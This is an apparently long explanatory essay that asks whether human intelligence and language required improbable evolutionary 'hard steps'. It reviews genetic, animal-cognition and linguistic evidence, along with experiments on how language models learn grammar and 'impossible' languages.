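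These constraints do not apply to an AI developer, who pays for a larger network with money and electricity and can sell abilities that would be useless to an elephant. The developer's advantage in training time could be especially large. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated how best to divide computing power between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. Shulman applied its results to the brain and concluded that a network the size of the human brain should ideally have millions of years of education. People don't live that long, so they learn from far less experience than their brains could use. If apes stopped at their present level because of limited energy and short lives, a developer might get beyond that level without discovering anything new.

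### Reasoning about relations

The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a new design in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that many animals notice relations they can see, such as one object being larger than another. But they thought only people could separate a relation from the things it connects and reason about how it resembles other relations. A person understands that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" involve the same animals in different roles. Penn and his colleagues proposed that this ability underlies people's use of analogy and language, and their reasoning about other minds and hidden causes.

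One test shows an animal a matching pair, such as two circles, and asks it to choose between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a star and a triangle. The squares are the correct choice because they also match each other. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell displays of 16 identical pictures from displays of 16 different ones, but they do much worse when the displays contain only a few pictures. Penn and his colleagues suggested that the animals judge how varied a display looks, without any concept of sameness.

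If this ability requires special circuits that are useless until complete, it could have been a hard step, and AI might need an equivalent. But crows may have evolved something similar. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues trained two crows to match identical pictures, and the birds then passed the relational test without training on it. A sceptic can reply that even two pictures can look more or less varied, so the crows might have used the simpler method too.

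Relational reasoning could also come from having more of an ordinary ability, working memory. Comparing two relations means holding at least four items in mind and keeping track of which belongs with which. An animal that can hold only two or three items would fail, and would appear to lack a mechanism for relational reasoning. The experiments can show that people are far better at the task, but they can't easily show whether the cause is a new circuit or a larger working memory.

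*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* argues for continuity between humans and other animals. It cites a comparison of many species that found no higher cognitive ability in people without some precursor in other animals, and it argues that anthropologists have struggled to find any single trait that explains our technology. It also questions whether ours was the first industrial civilisation, since evidence of one from hundreds of millions of years ago could be missing or hard to recognise. This possibility is a reason to be cautious about calling humans unique, but it isn't evidence that such a civilisation existed. Human abilities could also have had precursors and still depended on luck, because the last change to an old ability could still have been very unlikely.

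### Genes that only humans have

Several of the best-studied genetic changes in human brain evolution affect progenitors, the cells that divide to produce neurons before birth. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that some progenitors, called basal progenitors, can multiply further before they make neurons. Having more of them produces a larger cortex. In principle, one extra round of doubling would turn a gorilla's 8 billion cortical neurons into our 16 billion.

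The gene *ARHGAP11B* seems to have helped enlarge the human cortex. It arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and a later change to a single letter of DNA gave it its present effect. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reviews what happened when researchers added the gene to other animals. Mouse embryos made more basal progenitors, and in half the cases their normally smooth cortex developed folds. Marmoset fetuses grew a larger, folded cortex. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) found that ferrets with the gene produced neurons for longer.

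Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, tested the gene in chimpanzee organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Within two days, it doubled the proportion of basal progenitors among the descendants of the treated cells. Blocking the gene's action in human organoids reduced the number of dividing basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level. An organoid can't think, so this shows where extra neurons could come from, but not how they would affect a chimpanzee's thinking. The best hint comes from mice that carried the gene throughout their lives. They kept the extra neurons as adults and did better on cognitive tests.

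The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of another old gene, and they keep progenitors dividing for longer. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 sets of human chromosomes with 12 from other apes. The old gene had been duplicating in the ancestors of gorillas, chimpanzees and humans, apparently independently. But only the human copies have lost four letters of DNA near the end, which lets them produce a stable protein. The researchers date these working copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago.

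*Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026) points out that this roughly matches the first growth of hominin brains. It also warns that similar genes can overwrite parts of one another, which makes the dates less reliable and could make shared duplications look independent.

One human gene copy, *NOTCH2NLB*, may not enlarge the cortex by itself. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested it in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. It increased the number of first-generation progenitors, but not basal ones. A neighbouring gene, *NBPF14*, made more cells become basal progenitors, though on its own it might use up the first-generation ones. With both genes, the tissue produced more basal progenitors while the first-generation ones kept renewing themselves.

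A third gene, *SRGAP2C*, affects the connections between neurons more than the number of neurons. It appeared about 2.4 million years ago, and its protein blocks the protein of the gene it came from. In mice, it increased the connections in the cortex. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes four macaques that were given the gene and followed to the age of three. Their brains were smaller at first but kept growing after those of ordinary macaques had stopped, and their synapses matured later. They also planned and carried out movements better. Slow development is typical of people, so one gene may have helped give us more connections and more time to learn. Four monkeys are too few to show how large the effect is.

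### Changes in gene regulation

Humans and chimpanzees have mostly the same genes but use some of them differently. Researchers have found about 3,000 human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that barely changed in other mammals but changed quickly in our lineage. Many help control when and where nearby genes are active.

In 2015, a group reported that mice with the human version of one such region, HARE5, grew a larger cortex than mice with the chimpanzee version. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* objected that the two sets of mice might have received different numbers of copies at different places in the genome. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) used genome editing to study the region more carefully in mouse and primate models. They found that the human version changes how much progenitors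 multiply and how readily they produce neurons.

The effects can be small. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) examines a stretch of DNA only 442 letters long. The human and chimpanzee versions had subtly different effects on developing neural cells. Mice without the stretch had trouble adapting their behaviour. This shows that it matters to a mammal's brain, but not that the human version makes people more adaptable.

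*Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares organoids from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, concentrating on basal radial glia, the basal progenitors that seem most important for enlarging the cortex. In the human cells, 599 stretches of regulatory DNA were more accessible than in either ape's, which suggests they were more active. Many were already accessible in the apes' neurons, or to a lesser degree in their progenitors, so human cells seem to use existing regulatory DNA in new cell types or more strongly. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* (2026) finds that human accelerated regions are especially common in the regulatory DNA of basal radial glia.

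### Small adjustments or an unlikely combination?

Most of these findings look like adjustments to machinery that apes already had. *ARHGAP11B* needed two changes, but evolving it did not necessarily require crossing a fitness valley. Suppose the partial copy was harmless and had already spread through a population of 100,000 apes. A particular one-letter mutation occurs in roughly one in 300 million copies of a gene, so it would appear about once every 1,500 generations. If the mutation gave an advantage of 1%, about one in 50 such mutations would spread and the rest would die out by chance. The average wait would then be about 75,000 generations, or 2 million years, which is a tiny fraction of Earth's habitable window.

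*NOTCH2NLB* and *NBPF14* both seem necessary for the full effect, so they look more like an unlikely combination. But they lie next to each other, and geneticists think they evolved as a pair, so one duplication could have copied both. The combination also may not have been essential. Real and colleagues found *NOTCH2NLB* in only 46 of 69 sets of human chromosomes, often because a very similar gene had overwritten it. If chromosomes with and without the gene pair at random, about one person in nine has no copy.

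The 599 regulatory changes are weaker evidence for many small steps than they appear, because one mutation in a gene that controls others could make hundreds of switches more accessible at once. The experiments are also biased towards easy steps, because researchers usually add or remove one gene at a time and look for a visible effect. A change that helps only alongside five others would show no effect, and the researchers would probably move on to another gene.

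The genetic evidence makes it unlikely that enlarging the cortex was a hard step, but it is much less informative about whether humans also needed an improbable change in how the cortex works.

### A threshold between chimpanzees and people?

AI forecasters draw different conclusions from the same history. In the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the two sides. On his account, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that general intelligence goes from absent to human-level with little in between, and that this happened between chimpanzees and people. Paul Christiano, who formerly led research on making language models safe at OpenAI, sees a steady accumulation of more and more general ways of solving problems. Christiano thinks human evolution was unusually fast because general methods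 had not been very useful to earlier animals. Shulman also expects continuous progress. (Knowledge built up through culture could likewise have widened the gap between people and chimpanzees without a matching change in their brains.)

Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster in the discussion, understood Yudkowsky's position differently. She thought he meant that the important innovation came long before apes, somewhere between the dinosaurs and an early primate or bird, and that it let later brains improve more as they grew. She asked why the equivalent innovation in AI should still lie in the future, when it might have been neural networks or backpropagation. This is a good challenge to the argument that AI needs one more great insight because evolution needed one.

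Shulman said a sudden break in the graphs of AI progress on programming or difficult mathematics problems would count in Yudkowsky's favour if it came from one discovery rather than from more computing power. The discovery would have to matter much more than the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Yudkowsky thought such breaks more likely than Shulman did, but did not predict that any would happen within three years.

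Crossing a threshold doesn't require luck the way a hard step does, just as water that is heated gradually will boil without luck. If ape brains crossed a threshold because they kept growing, AI developers might see a sudden jump in ability from larger networks without any new discovery. The view that Shah attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore more a reason to expect surprises than to think human-level AI is out of reach. It would imply great difficulty only if getting past the threshold took a rare design.

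Shulman leans towards explaining human intelligence by brain size, experience and motivation, which he compares to a model's size, its training data and the goals developers reward. But he points out that brain volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on cognitive ability. The rest might include curiosity, attention and the willingness to follow a long chain of thought, as well as harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. He told Yudkowsky that he once had the same doubts about the evolutionary story, and that his explanations were still "not fully satisfying" without detailed evidence about those other genetic differences. Since then, we have learned much more from experiments about how our ancestors came to have so many neurons than about how those neurons learn.

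## Was language the last hard step?

Language is the leading candidate for an improbable change in how human brains work. Only one living species has it, it appeared late, and people rely on it to teach, plan together and do science. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat language, symbolic reasoning and human intelligence as a single transition, and Prokopenko and colleagues count symbolic language as one of evolution's two great bottlenecks. But language combines several abilities, and perhaps only one of them needed extraordinary luck to evolve.

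### Speech, words, sharing and nesting

Speech was probably not a hard step. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) points out that songbirds and parrots learn to imitate sounds in much the same way as human infants. Mammals in general may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*. Language doesn't require speech, since deaf people who sign have a full language.

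Other animals can learn words, at least in the sense of linking a symbol to a thing. A bonobo named Kanzi learned a large vocabulary of printed symbols, according to *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* (2026).

Willingness to share information is less common. Apes that have learned symbols use them mostly to ask for things. An animal that tells others where the food is can lose a meal, so natural selection favours sharing mainly among relatives (honeybees dance for their sisters) or among animals that return favours. This may have kept language rare without making it a matter of luck. A developer can simply reward a machine for giving useful answers.

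The best candidate for a hard step is nested structure, where one phrase sits inside another, as in "the brother of the woman who sold the boat". Bolhuis and colleagues know of no evidence for human-like syntax in any other species.

### One operation, one mutation?

Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick argue that nested structure comes from a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into one unit. Merge joins "the" and "apples", then joins the result to "ate". Because it can work on its own results, it has no built-in limit. Ten different words can be grouped in more than 34 million ways by joining two items at a time, though most make no sense. Merge can also reuse part of what it has already built. In "guess what boys eat", the word "what" opens the question and also stands for the thing eaten.

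Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Chomsky and Berwick, think Merge appeared suddenly in our own species. On this view, it first improved thought, and people expressed it in speech or signs only later. The oldest objects they accept as clearly symbolic are pierced shell beads from about 100,000 years ago, roughly 100,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. They also point out that a child from any population can learn any language, which suggests that the ability has not changed since it emerged. But we would expect the same uniformity if the ability had evolved slowly, as long as most of it had evolved before human populations separated.

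A step can happen suddenly without being hard. Suppose a change to one letter of DNA produced Merge and doubled the number of children its carriers had. At the mutation rate used earlier for *ARHGAP11B*, this mutation would appear about once every 1,500 generations in a population of 100,000 apes. It would spread about half the time, so the average wait would be about 3,000 generations, or 75,000 years. With only 10,000 apes, the wait would be about 750,000 years, but the step would still be easy.

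However, if this mutation had worked in any ape's brain, chimpanzees should have language too, because in a population of 100,000 it would have appeared more than 100 times since their lineage split from ours. So it must have depended on earlier changes that only our ancestors had. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, agree that many evolutionary steps came before Merge. Any extraordinary luck must then have been in those steps, or in a kind of mutation much rarer than a one-letter change.

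### How likely is such a powerful mutation?

The calculation above assumes that one mutation could have such a large effect. Berwick and Chomsky argued in a 2016 book that language arose too quickly for several mutations to have spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues tested this argument by comparing one mutation that has a very large effect with several that have smaller effects.

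They measure a mutation's benefit by *s*, the proportional increase in its carriers' offspring, so *s* = 1 means twice as many. They assume that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution:

p(s) = 30e^(−30s)

The average benefit is then about 3%, and the chance that a helpful mutation has a benefit of at least 1 is e^(−30), or about one in 10 trillion. Large mutations do have one advantage, which is that they are less likely to die out by chance. In all but the smallest populations, the chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone is about

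1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

This is 9% for a benefit of 0.1 and 49% for a benefit of 1. Even so, only about one in a trillion of the mutations that spread would be large enough to double the number of offspring. The average mutation that spreads would add 6% or 7%, so about 16 of them would give the same gain. In simulations with 1,500 individuals, nearly every run included at least one fairly large mutation, with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. This route need not be slow, because several mutations can spread at the same time.

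The figure of 30 is uncertain. De Boer and colleagues based it on a small set of measurements on viruses, which gave values between 37 and 53, and chose a lower number to avoid bias against large mutations. If the right figure for people were 10, about one in 4,000 successful mutations would be large enough.

The model also adds up the benefits of separate mutations, which assumes that partial progress is useful. If evolution could have reached language either by one leap or by many small steps, we should expect that it took the small steps. But if language required a leap, our having language would not show that the leap was likely, and by the same calculation it would be an extremely hard step.

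### Could there be half of Merge?

Berwick and Chomsky write that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be simple to describe without being simple to build from genes and neurons. It is also hard to imagine a half-formed ability to count or to walk on two legs, but nobody infers that a single mutation produced either.

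For example, Martins and Boeckx suggest that our ancestors could combine separate items before they could reuse part of an existing structure. Berwick and Chomsky accept that a formally simple operation may have taken several steps to evolve, but they reject this example. They point out that even "where are you going" involves reuse, and that each of the two proposed abilities is more complicated than plain Merge because it adds a restriction. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) argues instead that joining items in pairs, nesting them and moving them are separate properties that linguists have grouped under one term.

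Berwick and Chomsky's reply works against that proposal, but it doesn't show that a brain must acquire Merge all at once. Brains have limited memory, and an early version of Merge might have nested one phrase inside another only some of the time. Even now, most people struggle with "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died". An unreliable version would still have helped speakers make clear who did what to whom. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom defended a gradual view of this kind in 1990, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues liken it to the evolution of the eye.

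Bonobos may be able to combine meanings in a simple way. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, inferred what wild bonobos' calls meant from 700 recordings and notes on about 300 details of the context. They found four combinations whose meanings were related to those of their parts. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other, as "pumpkin" modifies "pie". In Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, one linguist suggested that the combinations might be more like idioms, and a cognitive scientist suspected that even the chemical signals of bacteria would meet most of the criteria.

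The University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* reports that researchers infer our ancestors were already combining calls at least 7 million years ago. If so, evolution had less left to do in our own lineage, which makes a hard step there somewhat less likely. But a pair of calls lacks the nested structure that sentences can have. The same problem arises with Japanese tits, small birds that respond to combined calls. Beckers, Huybregts and colleagues (2024) argue in *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations* that these responses do not show that the birds treat the calls as a single unit.

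Merge is easy for engineers to implement. The programming language Lisp, designed in 1958, builds nested lists by joining two items at a time. That did not enable Lisp programs to understand English, so the hard part for engineers must have been something else, such as connecting words with knowledge of the world.

### A rare combination of neutral changes

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how language could have been a hard step without a single giant mutation. Suppose nested language requires a particular set of genetic variants that neither help nor harm until all of them are present. Natural selection could not favour the variants separately, so each would have to spread by chance.

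At the rate used above, a particular neutral mutation occurs in a single line of descent about once every 300 million generations on average. It arises and spreads to the whole population equally often. The chance that it does so in the 240,000 generations since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.08%, and the chance that four specified variants all do so is about one in 2.4 trillion.

This example exaggerates the difficulty, because natural selection would help to spread the last variant once it completed the set. The number of different sets that would have worked matters more. If there were a billion, the odds would improve to about one in 2,400, and an engineer would also have far more working designs to find. Nobody has identified such a set of variants, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' example shows that a hard step is possible but is not evidence that one occurred.

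### Memory for order

Some researchers think the crucial change was in memory and came before grammar. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) analysed 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, sometimes even after thousands of trials. They seem to remember each stimulus as a fading trace, which gives only a rough idea of the order. An animal with such a memory would have trouble telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

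In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed bonobos a blue screen and a yellow screen one after the other. A bonobo earned food by pressing one button for a particular order and another button for any other sequence. Four bonobos did at least 2,300 trials each without learning to tell the sequences apart. Students given almost no instructions learned a version of the task almost immediately.

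*Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* (Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why exact memory for order is rare. An animal that can recognise 500 stimuli has 500 situations to learn about if it considers only the latest stimulus, but 250,000 if it considers the last two in order. In the paper's simulations, a learner that considered only the latest stimulus responded well to about 75% of situations after around 5,000 trials, while one that considered the last two needed more than 80,000. The extra memory is useful only to an animal that meets many useful sequences, has a long time to learn, and can ignore irrelevant details, as early humans probably could.

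If this is right, most animals lack language because its foundation would do them more harm than good, rather than because evolving it takes trillion-to-one luck. Computers also store the order of a sequence exactly and with few resources.

The evidence is still disputed. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025) reports that both people and chimpanzees distinguished sequences more easily when the order made causal sense. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that these results support their hypothesis.

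Results from Kanzi are also mixed. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* (2022) concludes that he could use word order to understand sentences whose meaning changes when two nouns trade places. But *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* found no evidence that he or two macaques used order to resolve ambiguity. The tasks differed, so both findings may be correct. Even a limited grasp of order in apes would give natural selection something to improve, making a hard step at this point less likely.

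### FOXP2 and NOVA1

Genetics once seemed to support a recent and sudden origin of language. People with certain damaging mutations in the gene *FOXP2* have severe difficulties with speech, and the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two places. In 2002, two research groups reported signs of recent natural selection on the gene. One group found evidence that a helpful variant had spread rapidly, in what is called a selective sweep, within the past 200,000 years. *FOXP2* became a "poster-child" for genes that might have helped make modern humans (Fisher, 2019).

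That group had studied only 20 people. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, reproduced the signal in a larger sample that mixed Africans with people of other ancestries. The signal disappeared when they analysed the two groups separately, so the mixture had probably caused it. Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group related to them, also had both changes to the protein. These findings remove the best genetic evidence for a recent leap, but they don't show that language evolved gradually, because *FOXP2* is only one of many genes involved.

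*NOVA1*, a more recent candidate, affects how neurons splice their RNA. Nearly everyone has a version of its protein that differs by one amino acid from the version in Neanderthals, Denisovans and most other mammals. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025), Tajima, Vargas and colleagues gave mice the human version. The mice developed normally, but both pups and adults made different calls.

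The researchers estimate that the human version of *NOVA1* gave an advantage of about 0.08%. A mutation that doubled the number of offspring would give an advantage more than 1,000 times as large. *NOVA1* therefore looks more like one modest improvement than the source of language, and we can infer little about grammar from a change in a mouse's squeaks. The change to *NOVA1* is also one of 61 protein changes that all or nearly all living people have and that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked.

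*The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* (2016) suggests that several such changes, each with a subtle effect, may together account for language. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* (2025) dates human genetic variants and finds two long periods of change, one from about 2.9 million to 300,000 years ago and the other from then until about 2,000 years ago. This is roughly what we would expect from gradual evolution. But researchers can link a variant to a trait only by comparing people who have it with people who don't, so they would miss a variant that everyone needs for language.

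### How old is language?

In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) use the human family tree to infer the latest date at which the capacity for language could have emerged. The first lasting split among living populations separated the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoisan peoples from everyone else. All the descendants have language, so the capacity for it was probably there before the split. Fifteen genetic studies date the split to between 53,000 and 210,000 years ago, with the middle of the estimates at about 135,000.

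*Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (2026) applies the same reasoning to music. That reasoning would work for almost any universal human ability, so we can learn nothing from it about how language began. The argument also has a gap, because the populations had children together after they separated, and a very useful later mutation could have spread between them.

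Language could be much older if Neanderthals had it. A Neanderthal hyoid, the bone that supports the tongue, closely resembles ours, and Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and may have decorated their bodies. Miyagawa and colleagues think that such behaviour became routine only in our species, after about 100,000 years ago. Martins and Boeckx give more weight to evidence that other human species made many of the objects that archaeologists once credited to *Homo sapiens*.

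If Neanderthals and modern humans inherited language from a common ancestor, it must be at least 600,000 years old. Our ancestors would then have had millions of years to evolve it after the split from chimpanzees, which undermines the claim that there was no time for several mutations. But language would still have evolved only once, so it could still have depended on a single improbable step earlier in our lineage.

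These differences in date hardly affect the hard-steps model, because a few hundred thousand years is a tiny part of the habitable window. The date when some animal was first ready for language matters more. If language needed a brain like that of the early members of our genus 2 million years ago, a hard step would come this soon afterward only about 0.2% of the time, compared with the 6% calculated earlier for a step that needed only an early primate.

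### What would settle it

The strongest evidence that language was not a hard step would be a second, independent origin. If biologists showed that parrots or whales put phrases inside phrases and understand the result, nested language could hardly be a trillion-to-one accident.

Without a second case of language evolving, researchers would need to know which genetic changes language requires and what each one does alone. If most were useful by themselves, language probably evolved without extraordinary luck. If several did nothing until the set was complete, a hard step would be much more plausible. People who lack one of the usual variants could help show which are essential. Tajima and colleagues searched 650,058 genetic sequences and found six without the human version of *NOVA1*, but the records were anonymous, so nobody knows how those people speak.

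For now, a gradual origin seems more likely, because combinations of calls in bonobos, partial versions of grammar and modest genetic changes all suggest that language could have evolved in useful steps. But this evidence doesn't rule out a single rare change in how the brain builds sentences. Whether other designs could also build sentences is a separate question, and the best way to test it is to build a machine that learns language.

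## What do language models show about a hard step at language?

Engineers have built machines that learn language without being given any grammar. A language model starts as a neural network with random weights. Given some training text, the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training software then uses backpropagation to make the word that actually follows a little more likely in similar contexts. A network that predicts "is" after "the keys to the cabinet" will make more errors than one that keeps track of the plural "keys", so training gradually favours keeping track.

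Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children could not learn grammar through general learning alone. The sentences a child hears fit endlessly many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complicated rules as the people around them. He concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language, which linguists call Universal Grammar. If those constraints arose by a trillion-to-one accident, and nothing can learn language without them, engineers would have had to find an equivalent. But if a general learner can acquire language, language does not require a rare design made for it.

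Large language models have acquired language in the everyday sense. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that people can now have long, fluent and coherent conversations with them. This is strong evidence that engineers can produce language ability without copying whatever prepares human brains for it. It is weaker evidence about how hard language was to evolve, because the models were trained on far more words than any child hears, and because people wrote those words.

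### Training on as many words as a child hears

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies suggesting that children handle syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. A training set of a trillion words is 20,000 times as large. Since 2023, researchers have tried to narrow this gap in the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train the best model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words.

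The usual test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. Ten times as much text cut the errors from 19% to 14%. If errors kept falling at that rate, the model would need about 1.3 billion words to match people, or 25 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, but the gap looks much smaller than 20,000 to one.

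The comparison favors the models in one way, since training usually repeats the same text three to ten times. The models also do much worse on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. To turn "the boy who is crying can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", which belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb, "is", would produce "is the boy who crying can swim". Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, a small model, scored 65% on a set of such difficult constructions after training on 10 million words. It did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and more text of any kind, up to 50 million words, did not help.

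Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful about networks learning to form questions. They describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) in which changing the training goal led networks to learn the correct rule from the same examples that had led earlier networks to the wrong one. However, those examples were not the speech that children hear.

GPT-2 scored the same on the grammar test whether its 4.3 million words of training text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, which suggests that models and children learn quite differently. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these experiments neither refute Chomsky nor show that Universal Grammar is necessary.

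Children may need less text than language models because they are born with some knowledge of grammar. It may also help that they can see what people are talking about, follow gestures and get replies, or the brain may be better than current networks at learning anything from few examples. Only the first explanation involves a design specific to language. None of the three prevents an engineer from making up the difference with more text.

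### "Impossible" languages

Chomsky also has an objection to models that succeed. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he and two co-authors wrote that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Quanta Magazine (2025) summarises this as a complaint that the models learn too well. For instance, no known language forms negatives by counting words from the start of a sentence. If children could not learn such a rule but a model can, the model lacks whatever limits children. Its success would then not explain why human languages resemble one another or how children learn them so quickly.

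Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training GPT-2 models on distorted versions of English, five for each version. They measured each model's perplexity, its average uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

In every comparison, the models had lower perplexity on ordinary English than on the distorted version. The hardest version put the words of each sentence in random order, and the next hardest used a fixed scramble for each sentence length. Reversing sentences made much less difference. In another version, the marker that makes a verb singular or plural came four words after the verb. This was only slightly harder for the models than a marker right after the verb, and they did learn the rule of counting four words, though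 more slowly.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that these results support Chomsky. A random order has no structure to learn, and a different scramble for every sentence length is in effect many languages at once, so any theory would predict that both are hard. But the models learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English.

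Hunter (2025) objects that the experiment never compared an impossible rule with one based on phrases. Placing a marker right after the verb depends no more on phrase structure than placing it four words later, so the difference in results could come from distance alone.

Two larger follow-ups reached conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on 12 languages with matching content and on distorted versions of each. For 11 of the languages, the real version had lower perplexity than every distorted one throughout training. The exception was Italian, which was roughly level with a version that swapped neighbouring words. But the models did not separate real languages from impossible ones in general. English with its words shuffled in groups of three was easier for them than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

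Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons between real and altered versions of nine languages. The real version was easier for the models to learn in only 28 of them, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, swapping the first and third words of every sentence made the language no harder to learn.

Both teams used GPT-2, but they divided text into words differently and used different training settings, and Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could change the result. A preference that depends on these details is probably weak. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from a bias toward patterns in which nearby words predict each other, which would explain why scrambling whole sentences impaired learning the most.

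Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can be informative without being limited to human languages. They think the models show that the biases a learner needs can be soft tendencies, and that some of these may be useful for much more than language. They add that people may not be limited to human languages either. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an "impossible" form of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment to support the opposite conclusion, because the volunteers used different brain regions for the two.

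Engineers can largely ignore this dispute, since a model that could also have learned backwards English has still learned English. The objection matters more for understanding human evolution. If models learn language differently from humans, humans may have a special design that evolved by luck, and the models would show only that other designs can also learn language. Those designs might have been useless to our ancestors, who had no large body of text to learn from.

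Engineers can also try to supply a missing bias through training. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that first trained on artificial structured data, which seemed to bias them towards natural language over scrambled versions of it. But Bowers and Mitchell say an earlier attempt to give models something like Universal Grammar did little to reduce how much text they needed.

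### Drawing the structure of a sentence

Choosing the better of two sentences is a limited test of grammar. It is harder to draw a sentence as a tree that shows which phrases sit inside which, as linguists do. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested four models on this kind of task, and their published tests include models from as late as 2024. They wrote 120 new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics graded each answer by majority vote.

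| Task | OpenAI's o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw a tree for a sentence with nested phrases | 87% | About 36% |
| Show where a moved word came from, as with "when" in a question | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Say where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | Below 14% |

One problem used the sentence "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." The o1 model diagrammed it correctly and then added another layer, in which a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired wrote the prose. Such sentences are very rare in ordinary text, so copying familiar word patterns would not have helped much. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

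The result makes it hard to argue that a network trained on strings of words can only handle strings of words. The models' training data surely included syntax textbooks, so they did not discover grammatical analysis on their own, but most fluent speakers could not draw these trees.

Language models have more trouble with deeper nesting. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes a test with 360 sentences nested up to six levels deep, half describing plausible events and half implausible ones. As the nesting deepened, models relied more on what was likely to be true and less on what the sentence meant. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) reports a harder test, with invented grammars nested ten levels deep and meaningless symbols in place of keywords. Recent models, including the GPT-5 series, had difficulty keeping the structure intact.

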